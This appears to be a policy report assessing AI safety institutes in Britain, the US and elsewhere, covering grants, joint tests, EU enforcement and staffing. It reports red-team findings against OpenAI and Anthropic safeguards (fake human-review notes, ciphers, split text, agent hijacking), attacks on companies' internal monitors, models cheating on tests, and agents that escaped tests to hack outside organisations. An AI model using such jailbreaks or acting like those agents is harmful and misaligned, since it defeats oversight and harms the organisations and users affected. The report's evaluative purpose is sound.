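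- Bengio had proposed Scientist AI by February 2025, in a paper that appears among the references of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
- The Stanford researchers' *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026), which came out a month before the awards, credits the Simons Foundation's programs.
- Baines and colleagues had money from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder.

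The grants may still help an existing project go faster or turn to a question it would otherwise have ignored, as the geolocation team did when it moved from robotics to privacy. But the institute does not deserve credit for everything its grantees publish.

The case for the grants is stronger where they brought in new people. Bergemann and Morris, both prominent economists, acknowledge no other funder in their paper. Philanthropists worried about catastrophic risks would also be less likely to pay for studies of AI in British courts or local councils, though the research councils might have.

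The Alignment Project has roughly three and a half times as much money as the AI Safety Fund, industry's joint effort. The fund has over $10 million and is run by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. It received more than 100 proposals in the round covered by the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Many of the fund's grants pay for tests of dangerous abilities, while many of the Alignment Project's go to mathematics and other theory, which limits their overlap.

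Company money in the Alignment Project is harder to count as a gain. OpenAI says it gave its grant because current methods may not scale, in which case the field will need "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" from outsiders. A company that believes this might have funded such research through another channel. The institute contributed by finding the projects and letting outside experts choose among them. This is still valuable, because researchers may find it easier to publish results that are awkward for a developer if the developer did not select them directly.

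### American guidance and standards

The American center has mainly shared guidance and voluntary standards. In 2024 it began drafting advice for developers on preventing misuse of their most capable models, and issued a second draft in January 2025, shortly before the change of administration. The current status of that draft is unclear.

More recent work concerns AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the center's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims to make agents secure and able to work with one another. It also cites a February 2026 concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity center on how to identify an agent and establish what it has permission to do. The July incident, in which one agent posed as several people, shows why this matters. But a concept paper is a very early step in writing a standard, and developers will be free to ignore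 the result.

### The International AI Safety Report

The British institute also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and surveys the scientific evidence. Bengio chairs the report, and independent experts write it with advice from a panel nominated by about 30 governments and several international organisations. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

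The arrangement gives the institute some influence over a report that cites its research agenda, one of more than 700 references in the 2026 edition. Bengio, who chairs the report, also founded an organisation that won one of the institute's grants. Both connections are public, and outside experts reviewed the grant proposals. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it makes it harder to treat the report as a fully independent check on the institute.

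Governments' use of the report is hard to trace. It describes the evidence but makes no policy recommendations, so a minister could rely on it without saying so. It is probably most useful to countries without an institute, whose officials can read the same evidence as British and American officials. Those officials also need newer sources, because the 2026 edition came out two months before the British institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

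## What did the institutes outside the UK and US deliver?

Most institutes outside the UK and the US have published guides to testing, but few have published results for particular models. Singapore and Japan have delivered the most. The EU AI Office has legal powers that no institute has, but it could not use them until August 2026.

### Testing bodies and coordinating offices

| Body | Start | Form and resources | Main work |
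|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Office inside a government IT agency | Guides to safety evaluation and red teaming |
| Singapore | May 2024 | University research center with earlier funding of S$50 million | Led multilingual joint tests; advice on testing whole systems |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | Regulator with over 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit | Code of practice; information requests to developers |
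| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state electronics research institute | Took part in joint tests |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Research grants; advice on what testers should disclose |
| France | January 2025 | Network of existing public bodies | Advice on testing with limited resources |
| India | Announced January 2025 | Government hub linked to universities | Research commissioned from universities |
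| Australia | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million | Two research projects under way |
| Germany | August 2026 | "Virtual" institute run by two existing agencies | Still setting up |

Some of these institutes are mainly coordinating offices. France's INESIA is not a separate legal entity and connects public bodies that already did related work, such as the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computing institute Inria. Their experts give France more capacity than INESIA's form suggests. India also relies on outside researchers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the institutes' International Network, and India is not among them.

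China is also outside the Network. Its nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. The association brings together universities and laboratories, which publish under their own names. In July 2025 one member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published tests of Chinese and American models. The tests covered seven kinds of risk, including hacking, biology and self-replication. They set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. The models are now old, but the list of risks is close to the British one.

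Japan's institute published two guides in September 2024. One lists ten things to check in an AI system, from toxic output to the quality of its data. The other explains how to plan, carry out and report on *red teaming*, in which a group attacks a system to find its flaws. Both are for companies that build or supply AI systems. Outsiders can't easily see how many companies follow the guides.

Japan also seems to have better access to models than most. Anthropic says "early access and technical information sharing" under its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes have helped governments. The company doesn't say there which models Japan received or when, so this is weaker evidence than a published test.

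Singapore's institute has concentrated on how AI behaves in the products and languages people use. Its 2026 paper for the Network, summarised by UK AISI, explains how to test an AI system as opposed to a model. A bank's chatbot, for example, consists of a model plus the bank's instructions, filters and customer records, so testing the model alone would miss a leak from the records. The paper advises testers to build realistic environments, measure both what the system achieves and how it gets there, and score the answers with a combination of fixed rules, AI graders and human judgment.

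### The Network drops "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US as chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. At the meeting, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, and three members presented a first joint test.

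A year later the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK became the network's coordinator, and the focus changed because of long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American bodies had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

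The new name describes a narrower aim. Governments can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on how much of it is too dangerous. The narrower aim probably made it easier for the US to stay in the Network. CAISI, the American center, hosted the San Diego meeting and wrote in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

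The Network completed its first guide in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside testers and builds on an American draft on the same subject. UK AISI says the guide covers how to choose a benchmark, how to get a model to perform at its best, what records to keep, and which settings and scoring rules testers must match to compare results.

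This advice is useful but basic, and the guide came out 20 months after the members first met. The British institute estimated in February that the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it doubled about four times in those 20 months. The members plan to turn next to AI agents, which were already the subject of the British institute's most worrying results.

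The Canadian and French institutes also wrote papers on open questions. The Canadian institute argues that testers should publish as much as they can about their aims and methods, withholding only details that would help an attacker or spoil the test, such as questions about biological weapons or a working jailbreak. The French institute advises testers who are short of time or computing power to ask first what decision a test will inform and which result would change it. They can then run a small, quick test and investigate further only if they find something.

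### What the joint tests found

The Network has run three joint testing exercises, and they revealed more about testing than about the models.

The first, in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. American, British and Singaporean testers examined its general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a text it had been given. They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could technical changes to make the model run more efficiently. For example, two teams may get different scores from identical questions if one lets the model reason before it answers and the other asks for an immediate answer.

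In any international comparison of test results, a gap of a few percentage points, such as between a British score and a Japanese one, may come from different test settings. The 2026 guide's advice on matching settings addresses this problem.

Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025, which tested whether safeguards still work in languages other than English. The testers used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. AI graders and people then judged the answers.

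The safeguards' strength varied by language and type of harm. The graders' reliability also varied, and the AI graders sometimes disagreed with the human reviewers. A poor score in Telugu can therefore mean either that the model gave a harmful answer or that the grader misread a harmless one. The testers recommended culturally appropriate translations and clearer instructions for human reviewers.

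The sample was large enough to detect only big differences. If the 6,000 prompts were spread evenly over the nine languages other than English, there would be about 130 per harm in each language. If a model refused half of those, the 95% margin of error would be roughly nine percentage points, even with perfect grading.

The third exercise, which UK AISI announced in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The testers ran tasks from public benchmarks on a mix of open and closed models. They focused on methodological problems and said little about how the models compared, so readers would learn almost nothing about any particular agent. The US helped lead the first exercise but is not among the named participants in the other two.

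These three exercises gave smaller institutes practice, and the second produced evidence that English-speaking testers would have struggled to gather alone. None of them gave governments an early warning about an unreleased model.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can compel developers to cooperate, and its powers under the AI Act escalate in steps. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the office begins by demanding information. If the answers are inadequate, or if the Commission's scientific panel warns of a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, whose access can include source code. It can order changes or take the model off the market only after finding a breach or a serious risk.

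Before an evaluation or an order, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company then offers to deal with a risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding, whereas a promise to a British minister has no legal force.

The companies' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Even now, it treats technical talks with companies as a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

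The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement started, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about how they assess and reduce large-scale risks.

In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers this. The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and these agents had escaped during tests. On a narrow reading, the Office's powers would be weakest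 before release, when a developer can still fix a model. One argument for a broader reading is that companies must tell the European Commission about their most advanced models while they are still building them.

By November the Commission was asking both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Three European organisations, backed by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations, market removals and fines. Their letter suggests that the Office had not used any of these measures by then.

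It is too early to call that a failure. Christoph points out that when the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Staffing is a more serious worry. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the safety unit has 40 or more people, most with technical backgrounds. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

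The only known EU tests of the newest models are being run by a different body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release, but testing of Anthropic's Mythos began only in September 2026. Anthropic had announced its first Mythos model that April and agreed in principle in June to give ENISA access. An American export ban caused part of the delay, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which version ENISA received.

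The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, although it had no legal power to demand access. So far, voluntary cooperation has given Britain earlier access than the EU has obtained through its law. The law has been more useful after incidents, because the Commission can require OpenAI and Anthropic to provide explanations that Britain can only request.

### Britain's agreements with Australia and Germany

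Britain signed a memorandum with Australia in May 2026 and published a joint statement with Germany in June. Under the memorandum, the two institutes plan to share information about AI capabilities and risks, exchange testing methods and do joint research, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* adds that they will exchange staff. The German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security* similarly promises to share good practice and align research. Neither the Australian overview nor the joint statement with Germany mentions access to unreleased models.

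Australia appears to be building some testing ability of its own. In a July 2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible, said the institute's staff included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind, and that it was testing frontier models "with technical partners" in its first month. He named neither the partners nor the models, so it is unclear how much of the testing the Australians did themselves. Anthropic has separately agreed to joint evaluations with the institute.

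Its two research projects are at an early stage. It is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to study what happens when many companies' AI agents interact. A false or malicious instruction might spread from agent to agent even if no single company has done anything wrong. The other project, led by the national science agency CSIRO with British support, is about how people can check the work of very capable AI. Charlton expected results by the end of 2026.

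The Australian institute's budget limits what it can attempt. Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute* lists the budget as A$29.9 million, roughly a quarter of what the British institute receives in a single year.

In July, Charlton defended leaving AI to existing regulators, but on 10 November Australia's government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, with mandatory incident reports and independent evaluations, according to *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026). The trigger came in June, when an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for Medicare statistics without permission. Nothing suggests that the institute's tests prompted the change. If the law passes in 2027 as planned, Australia will have both a scientific institute and a regulator that can demand evaluations, a combination Britain lacks.

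Germany is much further behind. Its National Security Council decided to create an institute on 8 June 2026, more than two years after Germany endorsed the idea at the Seoul summit. The government launched it on 31 August with staff from the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). The institute has an office in Berlin, but its legal form is not settled. Proposals for its annual budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million, close to British levels.

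Its parent agencies may make access harder. The Federal Network Agency helps enforce the EU's AI Act, so a developer might fear that information it shares voluntarily will be used in a case against it. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute could pass only general findings to the two agencies and withhold information about individual developers. They also argue for making the institute a state-owned company, which could pay experts more than ordinary German civil servants earn. They conclude that Germany will depend substantially on what foreign partners choose to share until the institute has built its own capacity.

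British help only partly reduces this dependence. A partner can download Inspect, follow the Engineering Playbook and learn from visiting British staff, then run tests on its own. But it cannot copy Britain's access to unreleased models. If it relies on British results instead, it may have no way to check the underlying records for cheating or a faulty prompt. Those results also depend on Britain keeping its access, so when the White House asked American developers to hold back models in September, any country waiting for British findings stood to lose them.

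Few of these countries need to repeat the whole British program. The British institute spent five months on its Zero Energy range, and another institute would learn little by copying it. That institute could learn more by testing whether a model's safeguards hold up in its country's languages, or whether an agent can get into a portal like Australia's. Singapore's multilingual exercise used open-weight models, which any institute can download without permission from a developer or the US government.

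## Did the institutes change what AI developers do?

The institutes did change what developers do, mainly by prompting them to fix flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described flaws that British and American testers found in their systems and the changes they made in response. No developer is publicly known to have delayed, limited or cancelled a release because of an institute's finding.

A company can respond to an institute by giving testers access to a model, mentioning their work in a system card, fixing a flaw they report, changing or delaying a release, or adopting a practice that it keeps for later models. Each response usually requires more of the company than the one before, so it is better evidence of influence. But even a major change counts only if the institute's work helped to cause it.

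| Step | Clearest public case | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024 | Both institutes |
| Public credit | Anthropic names both institutes among its outside testers | Anthropic |
| Repair | OpenAI fixes two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | OpenAI and the American center |
| Release decision | None | |
| Lasting practice | Anthropic restructures its defences against jailbreaks (a partial case) | Anthropic |

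### Access and credit

The two institutes published their first joint pre-release tests in late 2024. AISI lists a test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and a test of OpenAI's o1 in December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives o1's release date as 5 December, 13 days before AISI posted the findings. Pre-release access gives an institute the chance to influence a developer, but it does not show that the institute did so.

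The testers have since examined more than finished models. In November 2025 AISI reported testing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for *misalignment*, meaning goals or behavior its makers did not intend. In July 2026 it described attacking the internal monitoring systems of AI companies, which extends the testing from the companies' products to their own controls.

A developer can publicly credit an institute without having acted on its findings. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names the British and American bodies and METR as independent organizations that have tested its models. A credit in a system card similarly confirms that a test took place, and an institute could object if the description were wrong. To show influence, the card would also have to explain what the testers found and what the company then changed. Developers have some reason to leave this out, because a detailed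 description of a flaw can help attackers. But in September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave a good deal of this detail in separate accounts.

### Two repairs at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. In one, the American center looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its user on a computer and on websites. Early access helped the center's staff understand how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version.

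The testers found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. At first these seemed useless to an attacker because other parts of OpenAI's design prevented their use. The testers then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

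This is the clearest repair on record because OpenAI names who found the flaws, explains them, and says how quickly it responded. It also supports the case for testing after release. The center had seen the product early, but OpenAI says the center found these flaws through continued probing.

In the other project, the British institute tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May 2025 until the two releases in July and August, the institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for dangerous requests. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

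The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforces its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. One set of flaws let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports led to a change.

By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and their attempts set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker doing the same and closed the account.

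### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic published its account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day. It is mostly about Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions, some before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and some after. Anthropic does not separate the British findings from the American ones.

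| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| A false note claiming that a human had reviewed the text could get it past the classifiers | Patched the flaw |
| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them | Restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of flaw |
| Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests | Improved detection of disguised content |
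| Harmful text could pass if split into harmless-looking pieces | Improved its filters |
| An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |

The restructuring is the most important of these changes because, unlike a patch for a single vulnerability, a better design can protect against attacks that nobody has tried yet and may carry over to later models. Of the changes that developers have publicly traced to an institute's finding, the restructuring comes closest to being a lasting one.

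All these accounts come from organisations that benefit when the cooperation looks successful. The AI Security Institute welcomed both companies' posts, and CAISI described the improvements as a result of its own research and evaluations. Outsiders can do little to check these accounts. They are still fairly credible because they are specific and include some embarrassing details, such as a way to hijack OpenAI's product, which the company had little to gain from inventing.

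The repairs did not make the systems secure. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's testers had recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that after receiving such findings the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". The best-protected systems have become much harder to break, so the earlier repairs may still have helped.

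Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute highly effective, partly because it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models. That number is good evidence of the testers' skill, but a better measure of the institute's influence would be how many of those flaws developers fixed and kept fixed in the next model.

### Release decisions

The UK government wrote in 2025 that the institute's work helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". That may happen in private, but in the public cases where someone held a model back in 2026, the stated reason was not an institute's finding.

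OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company had shown officials what the models could do, so some judgement about risk may have played a part. But the article mentions neither the American center nor any test result, and a government can have this much influence over a release without any finding from its testers.

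Anthropic seems to have made its decisions more independently. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had already decided against a general release because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws around the world. The British institute published its findings six days later. The institute may have shared results with Anthropic earlier, but no public evidence connects those results to the decision.

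On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a six-week delay to the company's latest model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company's classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough for a model this capable. Anthropic also limited employees' use of the model, and Amodei said the delay could continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Johnson does not mention any institute finding as a reason for the decision. The institutes may have contributed indirectly, because their earlier attacks on Anthropic's classifiers showed the company how such defences fail.

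OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of the Zero Energy tests, which the model had won every time. The result had no visible effect on the launch date, but OpenAI may have taken the finding into account, since customers got a version with its cyber safeguards on.

No developer is publicly known to have delayed a model because of an institute's findings, which is moderate evidence that those findings have rarely, if ever, changed a release date. Anthropic has been willing to announce its own delays, and a company that postponed a model on an institute's advice would look good for saying so. Still, confidentiality could hide a delay, and developers may have no reason to wait if they repair flaws before launch, as OpenAI did in the months before GPT-5.

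### Would someone else have found the flaws?

AI developers have always had testers other than the institutes. OpenAI reports that its own staff and outsiders spent more than 5,000 hours testing its biological safeguards in three other campaigns. Anthropic pays members of the public for reporting flaws. METR and Apollo Research also test frontier models, and a company unhappy with one tester can often find another.

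There is good reason to think the American center made a difference with ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI appears to have released the product with the two flaws, so its own checks had missed them. Its staff or another tester might have found them eventually, but a criminal might have too. At the least, the center's work shortened the time that users were exposed.

The case is weaker for the biological safeguards, because the British institute was attacking prototypes that OpenAI was still improving, and other testers were working on the same problem. OpenAI also notes that the institute's unusual access exposed some failures that malicious users would have found much harder to reach. That access made the testing efficient, but some of the repaired flaws might never have led to harm.

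Government testers can use national security information that private firms lack, as the AI Security Institute argued in 2024, and Anthropic credits them with expertise in intelligence analysis and in how attackers operate. The published attacks do not seem to require secret information, since a skilled private tester could have thought of using a cipher or a false claim of human review. But a government would be very reluctant to publish a test based on intelligence about real weapons, so the public examples probably understate the government testers' advantage.

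An institute also has no product to sell to the companies it tests. Rishi Sunak told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". A private tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to be tactful. The British institute has reasons to be tactful too, because it depends on the same companies for access and for some of its grant money. In March 2025 its director said that developers share models because they want to know about dangers in their software (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). This motive explains why voluntary testing works at all, but it also suggests that companies would look for some of this help elsewhere if the institute closed.

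Private testers may soon see more than the institutes do. Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the British research organisation GovAI, explains why such access is useful. Many risks depend on how a developer uses and controls its models internally, which testers cannot learn by sending prompts from outside. The paper recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns.

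The New York Times reported that the British institute's researchers are not told how companies train their top models. If private testers inside the companies can see this information and publish freely, the case for the institute will rest more on its secret knowledge and its duty to the public. But if the companies limit what those testers can report, an outside government body will still have much to add.

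### Standards and laws

Institutes can also influence developers indirectly, if lawmakers or standards bodies turn their methods into requirements. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that institutes were well placed to help develop standards because they had technical staff, international contacts and the standing to bring a country's experts together. It compared three ways to organise the work: a group limited to the signatories of a declaration from the Seoul summit, one that added China, and one open to all countries.

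Little of this has reached developers so far. In 2025 the British institute's director said that people should not expect mature standards for current AI while developers were preparing for far more disruptive technology. The institutes' first joint guide, completed in July 2026, is written for testers.

The institutes' influence on law is harder to trace. Developers now face California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a similar law in New York, and the EU's code of practice, which explains how to comply with the AI Act. It is unclear how much the institutes shaped these rules. A citation of an institute's document in the legal text, or a statement by its drafters, would be good evidence. A resemblance between the rules and the institutes' advice would not be enough, because many organisations were developing the same ideas.

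The safety policies that developers write for themselves show the difficulty. Sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) relates developers' policies to guidance in the EU code and SB 53. In the report's first edition, METR found that every policy it studied used *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability such as being able to help develop a biological weapon.

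The British institute helped this process. In September 2024 it invited companies and researchers to a conference meant to speed up work on the policies, and it later published templates for *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. But the governments behind the summit, the companies and METR were also promoting the policies. The institute deserves some credit for them, and perhaps for the laws that resemble them, but nobody can say how much.

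Influencing how officials apply a law may be easier than influencing its text. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the US and abroad. If California officials adopted an institute's testing method, the institute's influence would be easy to see.

Some developers want the American center to have a larger role. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger center, and for Congress to build the approaches of existing state laws into a single national system. OpenAI has its own interest in this, since one national system would be simpler for it than a different law in each state. Amodei has suggested that new legislation could let the center decide when developers should pause training. That would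 give the center far more power over developers than any institute has now.

Britain's AI Security Institute is trying to change developers' practices through persuasion. On 12 October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, three weeks after the prime minister promised at the United Nations to work towards principles and standards for secure AI development. The institute warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear while a model is still in development. It sets out the practices and controls it considers most urgent, and plans to refine them with developers and others. The results could later inform formal technical standards, but the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

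A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak controls on training, internal use and containment among the gaps in Britain's approach. The MPs want laws as well as voluntary practice. The institute's voluntary approach is quicker and lets engineers correct bad ideas before they become law, but it depends on companies accepting burdens that their competitors may avoid.

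It is too early to expect much adoption. Anthropic plans to try waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones. This plan deals with the same stage of development as the proposals, but Johnson does not connect it to them. The proposals will have had a clear effect if several developers adopt one of the practices and credit the proposals for it.

### Does testing amount to endorsement?

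Critics worry that voluntary testing gives companies a government endorsement without making them meet any standard. When OpenAI offered the US government early access to its models, Schwartz wrote in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* that an official "stamp of approval" would help the company win trust, and that OpenAI would not want its competitors to get one first. He also warned that lobbying for favorable rules could undermine the US institute's purpose.

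The British institute says it does not certify models or endorse them as safe. Its publications support this, since they include findings that are unflattering to developers. The institute reported that every model it checked had cheated, and that OpenAI's latest models could take over a defended network.

Companies can benefit from working with an institute even when it endorses nothing. OpenAI wrote that its work with the two institutes builds trust in its systems and increases the adoption of AI. In the same announcement, it quoted the British institute's favorable view of its safeguards. The British government has also presented tests as good news, as it did with GPT-6 Astra in September. Readers could easily take news that the government tested a model to mean that it found the model safe.

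The institute makes this confusion more likely when it withholds the names of models that fail. In May 2026, its staff got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax while New York Times reporters watched. The reporters agreed not to name the chatbot for safety reasons. Keeping the name secret protects the public until the developer fixes the flaw. But if it stays secret after that, the developer can advertise that the institute tests its models, and customers never learn that this one failed.

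## What people, money and legal standing do the institutes have, and will they last?

The British institute has several times the staff and money of the American center. No statute establishes either body, so a prime minister or president can reorganise them or change their leaders without asking the legislature, as both governments did in 2026.

### Britain's budget and staff

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. In 2023 the government told Parliament that the taskforce had 14 researchers, according to Parallel Parliament. An early web page from the institute, probably written in 2024, mentions over 30 technical staff. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee praised the "impressive and growing" team and said the next government should help it recruit, Research Professional News reported. By July 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, according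 to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

The New York Times wrote in May 2026 that the institute had roughly 100 employees. This figure probably covers only the technical staff, because the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams.

| Body | Period | Staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2023 | 14 researchers, in the Taskforce | |
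| UK | About 2024 | Over 30 technical staff | |
| UK | Mid-2026 | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year |
| UK | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | | £240 million in total |
| US | Fiscal year 2026 | Less than a third of the British number | Up to $10 million from Congress, and about $5 million from a loan |
| US | Fiscal years 2027 to 2032, proposed | | $20 million a year |

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. According to its accounts, the department has set aside £240 million for the institute for the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. If the two figures cover the same costs, that would be a cut of about 9%, and more after inflation. They may not, because the £240 million comes from the department's research budget and the institute could have other money. The department's overview of its £15.5 billion spending in 2025–26 does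 not list the institute separately, so it is little help in comparing these figures with the institute's actual spending. The New York Times gives a total of £360 million in government backing but does not say which years it covers.

Even on the lower figure, the institute's funding commitment is unusually long for a body of this kind. But the department published the commitment on 14 July 2026, and eight days later the prime minister announced that he was breaking up the department. The government's fact sheet on the change does not mention the institute's funding.

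The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, including the national AI Research Resource and a program to build a much larger supercomputer. It shares these machines with other researchers, and their value is not part of its budget. They are most useful for research and for testing open-weight models. Closed models usually run on their developers' computers, and the institute still needs a developer's permission to test one.

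### Pay and turnover

The institute's staff come from technology companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, until recently the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

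Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many gave up industry pay worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times, and some describe their time at the institute as a "tour of duty". The chair, Ian Hogarth, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to nearly $900 billion by May 2026.

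The pay limit more likely reflects how much the government is willing to pay a civil servant than how much the institute can afford. If 100 technical staff all earned £145,000, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the £66 million budget. Even with pensions, taxes and other staff, the institute could probably afford to pay some specialists more.

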